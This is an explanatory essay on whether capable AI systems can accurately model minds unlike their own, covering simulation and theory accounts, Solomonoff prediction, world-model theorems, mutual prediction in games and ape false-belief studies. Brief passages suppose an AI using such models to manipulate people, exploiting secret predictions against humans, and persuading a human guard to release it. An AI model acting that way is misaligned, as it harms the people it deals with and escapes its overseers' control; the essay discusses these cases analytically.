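# Can capable AI accurately model minds very different from its own?

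## What it takes to model a different kind of mind

Theory of mind, or mentalizing, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others to explain or predict what they do. People use it mostly on other people, whose minds work much as their own do. AI systems that deal with humans, or with AI systems built differently from themselves, need something like it for minds that work differently. Researchers in AI safety want to know whether becoming more capable, meaning performing better across tasks, gives a system accurate models of such minds. A system with a good model of people could learn what they value, but it could also manipulate them more easily.

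Suppose a modeller (the system doing the predicting) must predict whether a person, the target (the mind it predicts), will choose $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. Both options are worth $5 on average, so average value does not determine the choice. The easiest method is for the modeller to ask what it would choose itself, which works well if the target decides the same way but poorly if the target needs exactly $10 for the fare home or has misheard the odds.

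Humans make mistakes of this kind about other humans. In three experiments, Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, found that participants expected others to be more risk seeking than themselves, for both gains and losses. Paying participants for accuracy did not remove the bias, but it disappeared when the person they were predicting was vivid rather than abstract. Four studies in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others’ Preferences Under Risk* point to a somewhat different error, in which people expect others to be closer to risk neutral (weighing only the average payoff) than those others actually are. The findings agree for a gamble like the $5 one, where most people prefer the sure money and a predictor will expect too much gambling. They agree less well where people like risk, because Hsee and Weber's participants still expected others to be more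 risk seeking than themselves, while the later studies found that people underestimate how risk seeking others are. In both cases, the predictors did not simply copy their own answers, but their predictions were still wrong.

### Forward and inverse models

A forward model predicts a target's behaviour from its beliefs and goals. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Steve wants a banana and believes that the local grocery store has some and his kitchen has none. A forward model would predict that he will head for the store. An inverse model infers beliefs and goals from behaviour, so if Steve is heading for the store, he probably wants something it sells. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe called this inference "inverse planning" because the observer takes a model of how intentions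 cause actions and runs it backwards.

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic of running it backwards:

P(mind | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | mind) × P(mind)

The middle term is the forward model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cautious people take the $10 gamble 10% of the time, bold people take it 70% of the time, and the two types are equally common. If a stranger takes the gamble, the chance that they are bold is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. But suppose the stranger is cautious and wrongly believes the chance of winning is 80%. If the forward model can't represent mistaken beliefs about the odds, it is misspecified, meaning its assumptions exclude the way the target really works, and every further gamble will make the modeller surer of the wrong conclusion.

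### Simulation and theory

Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have argued about where a forward model comes from, and they have two main answers, theory and simulation. In theory-based modelling, the modeller predicts the target from learned generalisations about it, much as an engineer uses aerodynamics to work out how an aeroplane will behave in a storm. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that children acquire such generalisations much as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about other people and revising them. Simulation is more like testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel, except that the modeller uses its own decision process instead of building a model. It feeds the target's situation, beliefs and goals into that process and takes the result as its prediction.

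The philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman introduced simulation as a rival to the theory view, partly because it was simpler. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) asks why a system would build a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. Goldman describes three stages: the simulator produces a pretend mental state, identifies what kind of state it is by introspection, and attributes it to the other person. Gordon thinks this is too laborious. In his account, the brain treats the facts as common to everyone until a prediction fails, then corrects only the part that failed, as video compression stores only what changes between frames. If someone walks into a puddle while looking at a phone, the observer stops assuming that the person's planning took the puddle into account, and changes nothing else.

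Simulating another mind depends on being similar to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected early on that if I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends entirely on my knowledge of physics, and pretending to be another person may be no different. Heal and Goldman agreed about the bridge. They replied that a system needs a theory to simulate something radically unlike itself, but can simply run the same process to simulate something relevantly similar. Gordon likewise expects the shared-world default to work well inside a small, close-knit group and to need extensive correction with people from distant cultures. Heal thinks simulation has limits even among humans. I can predict what someone will conclude from given beliefs by reasoning from those beliefs myself, but to predict what a drug will do to that person's mood, I need to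 know about the drug.

Simulation also has a characteristic error, projection, in which the modeller wrongly attributes its own knowledge, motives or reasoning to the target. To simulate someone else, the modeller has to keep its own beliefs and preferences out of the process, which Goldman calls quarantining them. Projection happens when quarantine fails. The best-known form is the curse of knowledge, in which people's own knowledge biases their judgement of what a less informed person thinks. *When Knowledge Is a Curse* describes this bias in both children and adults.

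Projection does not explain every mistake, however, and Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, built the main reply to simulation theorists on the mistakes it leaves unexplained. In one experiment she cites, a child and an adult see two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with yellow ones. Someone moves a bead from the red-and-green dish into a bag, and only the child knows that it is green. The child is then asked what colour the adult thinks it is. A child who simulated well would answer that the adult does not know, and one who projected would say green, but most four-year-olds say red. They seem to follow a false rule that anyone who is ignorant must be wrong. Adults have rules of this sort too. Husbands and wives expected their spouses to take more responsibility for good events than for bad ones, but the spouses took about equal responsibility for both.

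Saxe argues from the pattern of people's errors, reasoning that simulating another mind would produce errors in all directions, while relying on a wrong theory would produce the same error every time. This test doesn't cleanly separate the two accounts, because someone using a theory might also take their own beliefs as a quick guess at the target's, and so make egocentric errors without simulating anything. Most researchers now accept some hybrid of the two accounts, but they have not settled how much simulation and theory each contribute.

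### What makes one architecture different from another

A mind's architecture consists of its computation, learning history, drives, body, and limits of memory and speed. Minds also differ in what they know, but that is the easiest difference to correct for, because a simulator can change its inputs, for example by pretending to believe that the prize is $20. Changing the inputs can't correct for a different way of working out the answer, because the simulator would still be using the wrong process.

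Language models, the AI systems that learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it, differ from humans to a different degree on each of these. Their learning history overlaps only partly with ours. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, describes how children develop theory of mind between about three and seven, with help from joint attention, pretend play and conversations about what others want. Models learn almost entirely from language, and need several orders of magnitude more of it before the same competence begins to appear. This history affects their behaviour. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Later models that reason step by step do far better, but the probability of the answer still affects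 them. People show a similar but much smaller effect when they overlook typos in predictable sentences.

Human and model memory differ in kind as well as in size. A model that learned in training who a celebrity's parent is may fail to name the celebrity when given the parent, though it easily reverses the same fact when the fact is in the text it is given. Computation differs too. Researchers who looked inside models doing arithmetic found many narrow numerical rules of thumb rather than a general procedure. Speed limits also differ, since a model can read a long document in seconds, while a person under time pressure skims.

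A model also lacks a body and the drives that come with one. When it runs code or deletes a file, it gets feedback from the world, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that this feedback comes mostly as text and without physical stakes, since the model cannot die or hurt itself in any meaningful sense. A person facing the gamble may need the five dollars for dinner, while the model has never been hungry, though its training data includes many descriptions of hunger.

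Van Duijn and colleagues doubt that the human categories of simulation and theory apply to how a language model predicts a person. Simulation seems to require a body and an emotional life, yet models often write as a character, which is close to putting oneself in someone's place. Models could plausibly learn a theory of other minds from training text such as *Little Red Riding Hood*, whose plot depends on what the girl does not know about the figure in the bed. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, proposes as a principle that a machine with no evidence about another agent should begin by simulating it with its own thinking process. Much of the support for this comes from children, who start by modeling other humans. A machine starts out less similar to the people it models. Researchers would need to measure how far training on human writing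 has narrowed that difference by giving the model human habits of choice.

### What counts as accurate

A model of a mind can be right about a group's average and wrong about most of the people in it. Suppose 100 people each face the $5 gamble ten times. Forty take the sure money nine times, forty take it once, and twenty take it five times, so the group takes it in half of its choices. A modeller that predicts "five out of ten" for every person gets the group average right but is off by four choices for 80 of the 100 people.

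Suppose the task is now to predict each person's next choice. A score means little without a baseline and a noise ceiling. The baseline is a simple predictor that any claimed model of a mind must beat, and the noise ceiling is the best score a perfect predictor could reach given the randomness in the behaviour. If people vary at random around their usual rates, predicting from each person's exact rate gives 90% accuracy on the eighty consistent people and 50% on the other twenty, so the ceiling is 82%. Guessing from the group average gives 50%. A modeller that scores 74% covers three quarters of the distance from that baseline to the ceiling, but it does worse than the rule "the same as last time", which scores nearly 76% and contains no beliefs or desires. The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether a result looks like mindreading. The ceiling may also be higher than 82%, because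 some of the apparent noise may have causes that nobody recorded.

Predicting errors is harder than predicting sensible behaviour. People overestimate how logically others reason, and Saxe suggests that this is why Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's on judgement still surprise people. A modeller that assumed perfect logic would predict people well wherever they reason correctly, so a test made up mostly of such cases would not reveal the fault.

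Behaviour in new situations is an even stricter test, and some of the clearest evidence comes from outside psychology. van Duijn and colleagues describe models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. These predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, and the street map implied by their predictions contained many impossible streets. Models trained on planetary orbits traced the paths accurately but did not learn a law of force that carried over to new problems. The coverage of the training data seems to matter a good deal. A model of the board game Othello trained on random games passed coherence tests that a model trained on championship games failed, probably because expert players reach only a small part of the possible positions. Human writing is similarly selective, since it records what people found worth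 writing down.

The taxi models also show why predicting behaviour well does not prove that the modeller has its inner causes right. Cuzzolin holds that a machine theory of mind should also explain behaviour, unlike systems that forecast where a pedestrian will walk but cannot tell why. A forecast is enough for a car that has to brake in time, but a system that tries to learn what people want from what they do also needs their reasons.

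### Ability, use and concern

A system that can model a mind may not do so unprompted. Language models often answer correctly when asked what a character believes, for instance in the false-belief task, where the character has missed a change that the reader saw. But they often fail to use the same insight in a game. Van Duijn and colleagues consider that the ability may be missing, present but unused, or unconnected to the choice of action. Models do better when researchers have them reason explicitly about the other player first, which favours the view that the ability is present but unused. Perhaps models use it only when the text looks like a puzzle about minds. They sometimes apply false-belief reasoning to a story merely because it resembles the classic test, even though the character knows the truth.

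A modeller can also model a mind accurately without caring about it. A chess player imagines being in the opponent's place in order to win, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading sympathy or benevolence into the word "empathy" when it refers to this kind of imagining. Gordon has argued that we see something as having a mind at all, as another "I", only if we can imagine ourselves in its place. The encyclopedia replies that even if Gordon is right, a modeller that can't do this might still predict people from a theory of their internal states, without ever regarding them as subjects.

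## Theoretical arguments for and against accurate modelling

A modeller that cannot put itself in a target's place has to learn from the target's behaviour. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that an ideal learner would eventually predict any target that a computer could imitate, and that an agent needs a model of its surroundings to be competent at a wide enough range of tasks. They have also proved that prediction can fail when the modeller and the target are trying to predict each other.

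### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data. It starts by giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simple explanations count for more. As data arrive, it raises the weight of programs that predicted them well, lowers the weight of the others, and uses the weighted average as its next prediction. In 1978, Solomonoff proved a limit on the total error this predictor can expect to make. For a source that produces 0s and 1s, and leaving aside a small constant,

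sum of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

where K is the complexity of the source, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the same probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the limit as K × ln 2, which is twice as large because it counts the error on both symbols.

The proof starts from the true program's weight, which is about 2^−K. The weighted average therefore gives any sequence of data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true program gives it. This means that, however long the sequence, the predictor's total log loss is at most K bits more than that of someone who knew the true program from the start. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on total squared error. If K is 1,000, the limit is about 347, which over a million predictions is a typical error of less than two percentage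 points.

This proof applies to any source whose probabilities some program could reproduce, whether the source is a brain, a language model or a weather system. The target's architecture matters only through K, because a mind that takes a longer program to describe leads to more errors before the predictions settle. The modeller's programming language also matters slightly. If it has short commands for the modeller's own kind of reasoning, then minds like the modeller's have shorter programs. But switching languages changes a program's length by at most the length of a translator between them, so a strange architecture causes some extra errors early on and none after that.

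The guarantee is much weaker for a complicated source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for one person is a billion bits long, and that this person makes one two-way choice every waking second for 80 years, about 1.7 billion choices. The limit then allows an average squared error of about 0.21, but the average from always answering 50% would never be above 0.25. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* accordingly presents Solomonoff's result as a justification for predicting long sequences of low complexity.

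In practice, a predictor could use what it has learned about other people to model a new person. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that a predictor's future error is limited roughly by the complexity of the source given the data already seen. A predictor that has observed millions of people therefore has to learn only how the next person differs from them. The first example of a new kind of mind would be harder to learn than later examples.

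Real systems can only approximate Solomonoff's predictor, because running it exactly would require running every program, including those that never finish. Developers train language models to predict text from many different sources, and a model that did this perfectly would behave like a weighted average of those sources, with the common ones weighted most. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines models whose training falls slightly short of perfection. Their extra error, averaged over the sources by weight, is about as small as the shortfall, but their extra error on a single rare source can be very large.

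In their construction, a predictor matches the ideal one except after a particular opening, to which the ideal predictor assigns a probability of one in a million. After that opening, it gives 50:50 odds for each of the next thousand symbols. On average this adds at most a thousandth of a bit of error, far too little to affect an overall score. But if a source always begins with that opening, the predictor always gives 50:50 odds for the thousand symbols that follow. In the worst case, the extra error doubles with each additional bit of the source's complexity.

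Li and Teng offer this as an explanation of why language models do well on benchmarks and badly in unusual situations. It also applies to unfamiliar minds, because training text contains much more evidence about people who write a lot than about people who rarely write or AI systems of a new design. A model could therefore predict these underrepresented minds badly and still have an excellent average score. Giving them more weight in training reduces the worst-case error, which is why Li and Teng argue for fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and for adding artificial data about rare cases.

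### From competence to a model of the environment

Solomonoff's predictor only makes predictions. Other theorists have tried to show that systems that act must contain a model of their surroundings, even if nobody built one in. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published what became known as the good regulator theorem. They claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, where a regulator is anything that keeps a system within desired limits, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room.

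Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish this. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious objection. Conant and Ashby showed, under strong assumptions, that the best regulator always responds to a given state of the system with the same action, and they counted this rule as the model. But the rule could be to take the same action in every state. By that standard, a chatbot that kept all its users calm by agreeing with everything they wrote would be a model of its users.

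Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem by changing what counts as a model. They proved that whenever a regulator succeeds, an observer can consistently interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which it updates as signals come in. They accept that these beliefs may be trivial, so the agreeable chatbot would again count as having a model, even though its only belief would be that agreeing works.

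Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by considering an agent that must pursue many different goals, including ones with many steps in order, and succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They proved that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can use them to work out how its environment behaves. The agent must therefore contain that information, however its developers trained it.

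The proof uses a kind of bet. Suppose an agent makes repeated offers to a customer who accepts each one with a probability of 30%. The agent can aim for the customer to accept either at most k of the next 50 offers or more than k, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent will pick "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching at around 15. We can then recover the 30% by dividing 15 by 50, without asking the agent for a prediction.

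If P is the true probability of an outcome, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ how far its success rate falls short of the best possible, then the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P at 30% and δ at 10%, this is just under 10 percentage points for goals of 50 steps and about 2 points for goals of 1,000 steps. An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. In a small simulated world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

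*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random. Such agents must fall less than 50% short of the best possible performance, because an agent's choices give no information about its world model if it flips a coin between the two goals in the bet. The paper also showed that much simpler goals are enough for the proof when agents don't randomise.

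### When the environment includes people

None of these theorems mentions people, but people are part of the environment of any AI system that sells, teaches, negotiates or answers questions. If such a system can steer people towards many different long-range outcomes, the argument suggests it must contain a predictive model of them. Whether the proof itself covers this case depends on how well people fit its assumptions.

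Richens and colleagues assume that the environment follows fixed rules and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. These assumptions fit a large population better than an individual, because people learn from what happens to them. A customer who has heard ten offers is not in the same state as one who has heard none, and no action will make them forget. Counting the customer's whole history as part of the state would keep the rules fixed, but then no state would recur and the agent could not repeat the bet. A company that makes the same offer to thousands of new customers, however, meets nearly the same situation each time. The theorem therefore gives more support to the claim that the company's agent knows how customers behave on average than to the claim that it understands any one of them.

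The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, but a person's beliefs and desires are hidden. Cifuentes's version allows for hidden states, but this helps only partly, because the goals in the proof refer to the true hidden states and an agent can achieve such a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe need not know the hidden world at all. An AI system rewarded when a customer clicks "buy" has an observable goal. To reward it instead when the customer actually wants the product, its developers would need some way to check whether the customer does.

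*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) offers a more useful result for hidden states. Suppose two histories look the same at the latest moment but require opposite predictions about what comes next. An agent whose memory treats them as identical must get at least one prediction wrong, so an agent that does well on such cases must have a memory that separates them. In the earlier example, the bold person who gambles on $10 and the cautious person who gambles only because they misheard the odds look alike until someone corrects the odds, after which the cautious one stops gambling. An agent that has to predict what each will do after the correction needs to track something like a belief. If nobody ever corrects the odds, the agent can treat the two people as the same without predicting any worse. Nayebi concludes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal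 states "never tested by the goals".

The tests also determine how much detail the agent needs. Nayebi showed that simple yes-or-no bets reveal only whether an agent considers an outcome more likely than not, so two agents could bet identically while one puts the chance at 55% and the other at 95%. Recovering the actual probability requires bets at many different odds. Even a perfect model of what follows each action leaves some questions unanswered, such as what a particular customer would have done at a different price, given what they did at the real one. Questions about why a person acted are often of this kind.

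Short-range goals require even less modelling. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about how likely different outcomes are. An AI system rewarded for the user's reaction to its next message is close to this case. The error allowed for a rare outcome can also be much larger than the outcome's probability. If one user in 10,000 reacts to a remark by harming themselves, an agent could meet the standard even if its model left this reaction out.

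The theorems also assume that the agent is competent at steering this particular environment. A system that excels at proving theorems or writing software may never have had to steer a person through a long series of steps, so its skill in those areas does not guarantee that it models people accurately. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

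### When the target predicts the predictor

So far, the target has ignored the modeller, but in matching pennies it has good reason to take the modeller into account. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. To win reliably, the matcher has to predict the other player.

Suppose the matcher is a computer program and the other player has a copy of it. Before each round, this player runs the copy to find the probability the program gives heads, then shows tails if it is 50% or more and heads otherwise. The program therefore never gives more than 50% to the side shown. If it gives heads 80%, the player shows tails and the squared error is 0.64. The program does best by answering 50% every time, but its error is still 0.25 per round, so the total grows without limit as the game goes on. More data won't help, because the copy learns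 whatever the program learns.

This is consistent with Solomonoff's result. The contrary player is a program only slightly longer than the matcher's, so Solomonoff's ideal predictor would soon learn to predict it and win. But no computer can run the ideal predictor. Any predictor that a computer can run will fail against some target that a computer can also run, so no real system can match Solomonoff's guarantee for every target.

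Game theorists have studied a gentler version in which both players try to learn about each other honestly. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that this can succeed if each player's initial beliefs give at least some probability to the strategy the other is actually using, a condition called a grain of truth. If both players then update by Bayes' rule and respond as well as they can to their beliefs, their predictions become accurate. In an endlessly repeated game, their behaviour also comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

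The grain of truth requirement is very hard to meet, though it sounds modest. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response to this belief is another strategy of the same form, so both players have a grain of truth. But if each also considers it possible that the other plays tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is a strategy that neither had considered.

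Adding the missing strategy to the list doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second player's best response changes once it takes the first player's new strategy into account, perhaps to a strategy the first player has left out. Adding that strategy changes the first player's best response, and so on. Working out the best response to a large set of strategies usually takes more computing power than any strategy in the set, so the player who does it tends to end up with a strategy outside the set.

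John Nachbar (1997, 2005) and Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) proved impossibility results. As Leike and colleagues summarise them, no set of strategies with a grain of truth can have all of certain properties that one might reasonably want. Before 2016, researchers had found sets with a grain of truth only for small examples like the prisoner's dilemma above.

Leike and colleagues got around this circularity with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and others had introduced the year before. A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output 1 with a probability above a given level. The other program may also query the oracle, even about itself. This would normally lead to paradox, as when a program queries the oracle about its own likely output and then does the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox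 because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the given level. For the program that does the opposite, the only consistent answer is a 50:50 random one, so the program does each thing half the time. The oracle is right about the program's probabilities but can't predict what it will do on any one run.

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a set of strategies that includes everything a computer could do, along with the best responses to beliefs about the set. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that an agent with beliefs over such a set has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other equally powerful agents. The impossibility results therefore don't rule out mutual prediction among ideal reasoners. But no computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approach one by revising its answers forever,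 but it can't determine how close it is at any point.

Even with a grain of truth, an agent still has gaps in what it learns. Leike and colleagues point out that when a single mistake can do permanent damage, an agent that acts optimally given its beliefs will avoid actions it believes are dangerous, so it never finds out whether they are. For example, a salesperson who is sure that mentioning a competitor will lose the customer for good never learns how the customer would have reacted. The salesperson's predictions might be right on every call even though their model of the customer is false.

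An agent that deals with others is part of the world it predicts, but most theories treat it as standing outside that world. Meulemans and colleagues instead model "embedded" agents, which form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and so predict their own actions along with everything else. With a device related to the reflective oracle, these ideal agents can predict each other consistently, without the endless regress of "I think that you think that I think".

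Even an ideal predictor that treats itself as part of the world starts with an advantage in modelling minds like its own. It prefers simple explanations, and a universe whose inhabitants run on related programs takes less space to describe than one in which each works differently, so it gives the first kind of universe more weight. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such an agent will always begin by treating its own behaviour as some evidence of how others will behave. This makes its predictions more accurate when the others really are similar, as with two copies of one AI model. In a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, for example, an embedded agent may cooperate because it expects the copy to choose as it does. With dissimilar minds, the same tendency is a mild form of projection, which the agent has to unlearn from evidence.

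### When the modeller has far more computing power

The contrary player in matching pennies wins by running a copy of the predictor. A person facing a large AI system can't do this, because nobody can carry out trillions of calculations in their head. The grain of truth condition also becomes easier to meet. For the modeller's predictions to become accurate, only the modeller's beliefs have to include the target's strategy. The target's picture of the modeller can be crude or completely wrong, since the modeller can include that picture in its account of the target. The circularity that arises when equals model each other can therefore be avoided when one side can consider everything the other might be doing, and an AI system with a large enough advantage over humans could escape the impossibility results in its dealings with them.

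The advantage of greater computing power has limits. Someone who decides by flipping a fair coin will break even on average at matching pennies against any opponent, because nothing about their choices can be predicted beyond the odds. Computing power also can't replace missing observations. If two explanations of a person fit everything the modeller has seen and differ only about a situation that has never come up, more computation won't settle which is right unless one was less plausible to begin with.

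The target may also learn the prediction without having to compute it. If a shop tells a customer that its system expects them to buy, the customer can prove the prediction wrong by walking out, which takes no computing power. A person can also ask another AI system what the first one is likely to expect. An AI system is in the strongest position when it keeps its predictions secret and the people it predicts have no AI help. Two AI systems of the same generation are in something like the original game. When a person or an older model tries to predict a more powerful newer model, the newer model can anticipate the prediction and adapt to it.

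### Modelling people from outside

An AI system capable enough to model people might not do it the way people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that human empathy is a form of simulation in which people use their own brains to model others, which works because they have the same kind of brain. An AI system without that kind of brain could model people from the outside, as people have to model a suspension bridge.

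Solomonoff's result supports the view that an AI could, in principle, accurately model minds very different from its own, since his predictor does not work by putting itself in anyone's place. The result does not show that this is easy. A system that models people this way has to learn from data what people understand about each other with little effort because they have human brains themselves. Such a system is less prone to projection, but it also has no particular reason to care about what it finds, because predicting that someone will be in pain would not involve running anything like pain.

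Yudkowsky's argument applies most clearly to an AI system that learned about people as one subject among many. It applies less clearly to language models, because one way to predict human writing is to acquire processes somewhat like those people use.

### Alien concepts or shared ones

An AI system that models people from outside may not use concepts such as belief, desire or embarrassment. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) attributes most of the two writers' disagreement about the danger of AI to whether AI systems will use human concepts. Wentworth expects many human concepts to be "natural abstractions", ways of dividing up the world that any capable learner would find useful. Yudkowsky, in Wentworth's reading, instead expects AI systems to think in concepts that are fundamentally foreign to humans, and increasingly so as the systems become more powerful.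 Wentworth puts the chance that this view is right at 10 to 20%.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is less sweeping. He would not be surprised to find something like the concept of an electron inside an AI system, because any learner can discover electrons in the world. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on how the thinker's own mind works. His example is the concept "easy to understand", which humans have because thinking takes them effort. An AI system that feels no such effort might instead sort problems by which of its methods can solve them. Yudkowsky thinks human values also depend heavily on how human minds work. Several commenters doubt this. One argues that an AI system that has to predict people will probably represent their values fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them.

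The opposing view is that capable systems become more alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which states that general pressures on learning drive different AI systems towards a shared statistical model of reality. Nayebi connects it with studies since 2014 in which artificial networks that had learned more general tasks more closely resembled brain areas for vision, hearing, movement and language. A 2025 study extended the comparison to the whole brain of the larval zebrafish. These findings suggest that a system can develop brain-like representations without having a biological brain, though most of them concern perception and movement rather than understanding other minds.

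Nayebi also proved a convergence result. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinction that the tests don't require, then their memories must divide the world in the same way, apart from the labels. But real systems remember plenty that no test requires, and a person and an AI system rarely face the same tests. People have to judge every day whether a friend is hurt or a colleague is bored. An AI system would be under pressure to draw the same distinctions if it had to make the same judgements, but not if it only had to predict what people will buy.

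The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. Both allow for shared concepts of the physical world, and Nayebi's theorem allows the differences Yudkowsky describes wherever the tests differ. Both views also concern which concepts a system uses, which is separate from how well it predicts. A system that simulated a person atom by atom would predict them very well without any concept of wanting or believing, and its overseers would have trouble reading its predictions from its internal workings.

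But a missing concept could also make predictions worse. One commenter on Wentworth's essay asked whether an AI system without the concept "easy to understand" might be poor at talking a human guard into releasing it, because its arguments might be too complex for the guard to follow. To succeed, the system would have to learn from people's reactions which arguments they can follow, even if it stored that knowledge in a form no human would recognise.

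## How animals and people read minds unlike their own

For almost fifty years, psychologists have tested whether apes attribute thoughts and wishes to others. In many of the best-known experiments the ape watches a human, so they also test whether one species can model the mind of another. Apes are a fairly easy case because, unlike machines, they share most of their evolutionary history and much of their body plan with us.

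### Apes watching people

Premack and Woodruff (1978), who coined the term "theory of mind", showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah short videos of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. They paused each video and let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed the man solving the problem. The trainer left the room while she chose so that he could not give away the answer. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

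All three errors came on the same problem, in which the man had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before he could push it aside. Premack and Woodruff suggest that chimpanzees are so strong that Sarah was unlikely to see why he should bother removing the blocks. If so, she was projecting her own strength onto him. But the chimpanzees that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tested decades earlier had largely failed to solve this problem themselves, so Sarah may not have known the solution. She got it right on her last three attempts.

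The man in the first videos was Keith, Sarah's favourite trainer. Premack and Woodruff filmed the same problems again with a man they call Bill, for whom she showed no affection, and added photographs of failures, such as the actor falling over the box. Sarah chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith and twice out of eight for Bill. If she had only been asking what she would do in the actor's place, she would have chosen the same way for both men, so the result counts against that explanation. But it is weak evidence that she could predict two people differently, because she may have been choosing what she would like to see happen to each man. Premack and Woodruff raise this possibility but call it unlikely, and they point out that she might simply have preferred certain photographs.

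Another of their tests was more relevant to whether chimpanzees can model different minds. Sarah watched a woman and a four-year-old girl attempt the same six tasks, and she picked the successful outcome five times out of six for each. Children of about that age can do all six tasks, so her answers may have been accurate for both. They don't show whether she would have expected less of the girl on a harder task. Premack and Woodruff also point out that Sarah had little experience of children. They considered the accuracy of a chimpanzee's theory of mind too difficult to test and left it for later. Most research on apes since then has also asked whether they attribute mental states at all.

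False beliefs proved harder to study than goals. Thirty years after the work with Sarah, Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but none that they understand when someone is mistaken. Apes had failed every test that required them to act on another's false belief. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tracked apes' eye movements instead.

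In one video shown to apes, an apelike character steals a stone from a man and hides it in one of two boxes while the man watches. The man leaves, and the character takes the stone away. The man then comes back and reaches towards the space between the boxes. An ape that has followed events knows that both boxes are empty, so it has no reason to prefer either unless it expects the man to search where he thinks the stone is. Of the 22 apes that looked at a box, 17 looked first at the one where he would think the stone was. In a similar video with haystacks, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the place where the man would expect to find what he was looking for. A split at least that uneven would come up by chance about one time in ten, but the combined result for the 29 apes that saw both videos was much less likely to be due to chance.

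Later results are mixed. Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, reported that apes could also tell true from false beliefs when they had to help a person rather than just look. But in both experiments in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (2025), chimpanzees did not take into account what a competitor on a screen preferred. The stakes may have been too low, or the competitor's preferences too hard to see.

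### Would a rule about behaviour do as well?

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that experiments of this type cannot reveal a theory of mind, however well the apes do. Their example was a study in which a low-ranking chimpanzee was more willing to approach hidden food if a dominant one had not watched someone hide it. A mind-reading chimpanzee would reason that the dominant faced the food, so he saw it, knows where it is, and will go for it. But a chimpanzee could make the same prediction without considering what the dominant saw or knows, by using the rule that a dominant who faced the food will go for it. Mental states are invisible, so anyone who infers one has to start from something visible, and a behavioral rule can always start from the same thing.

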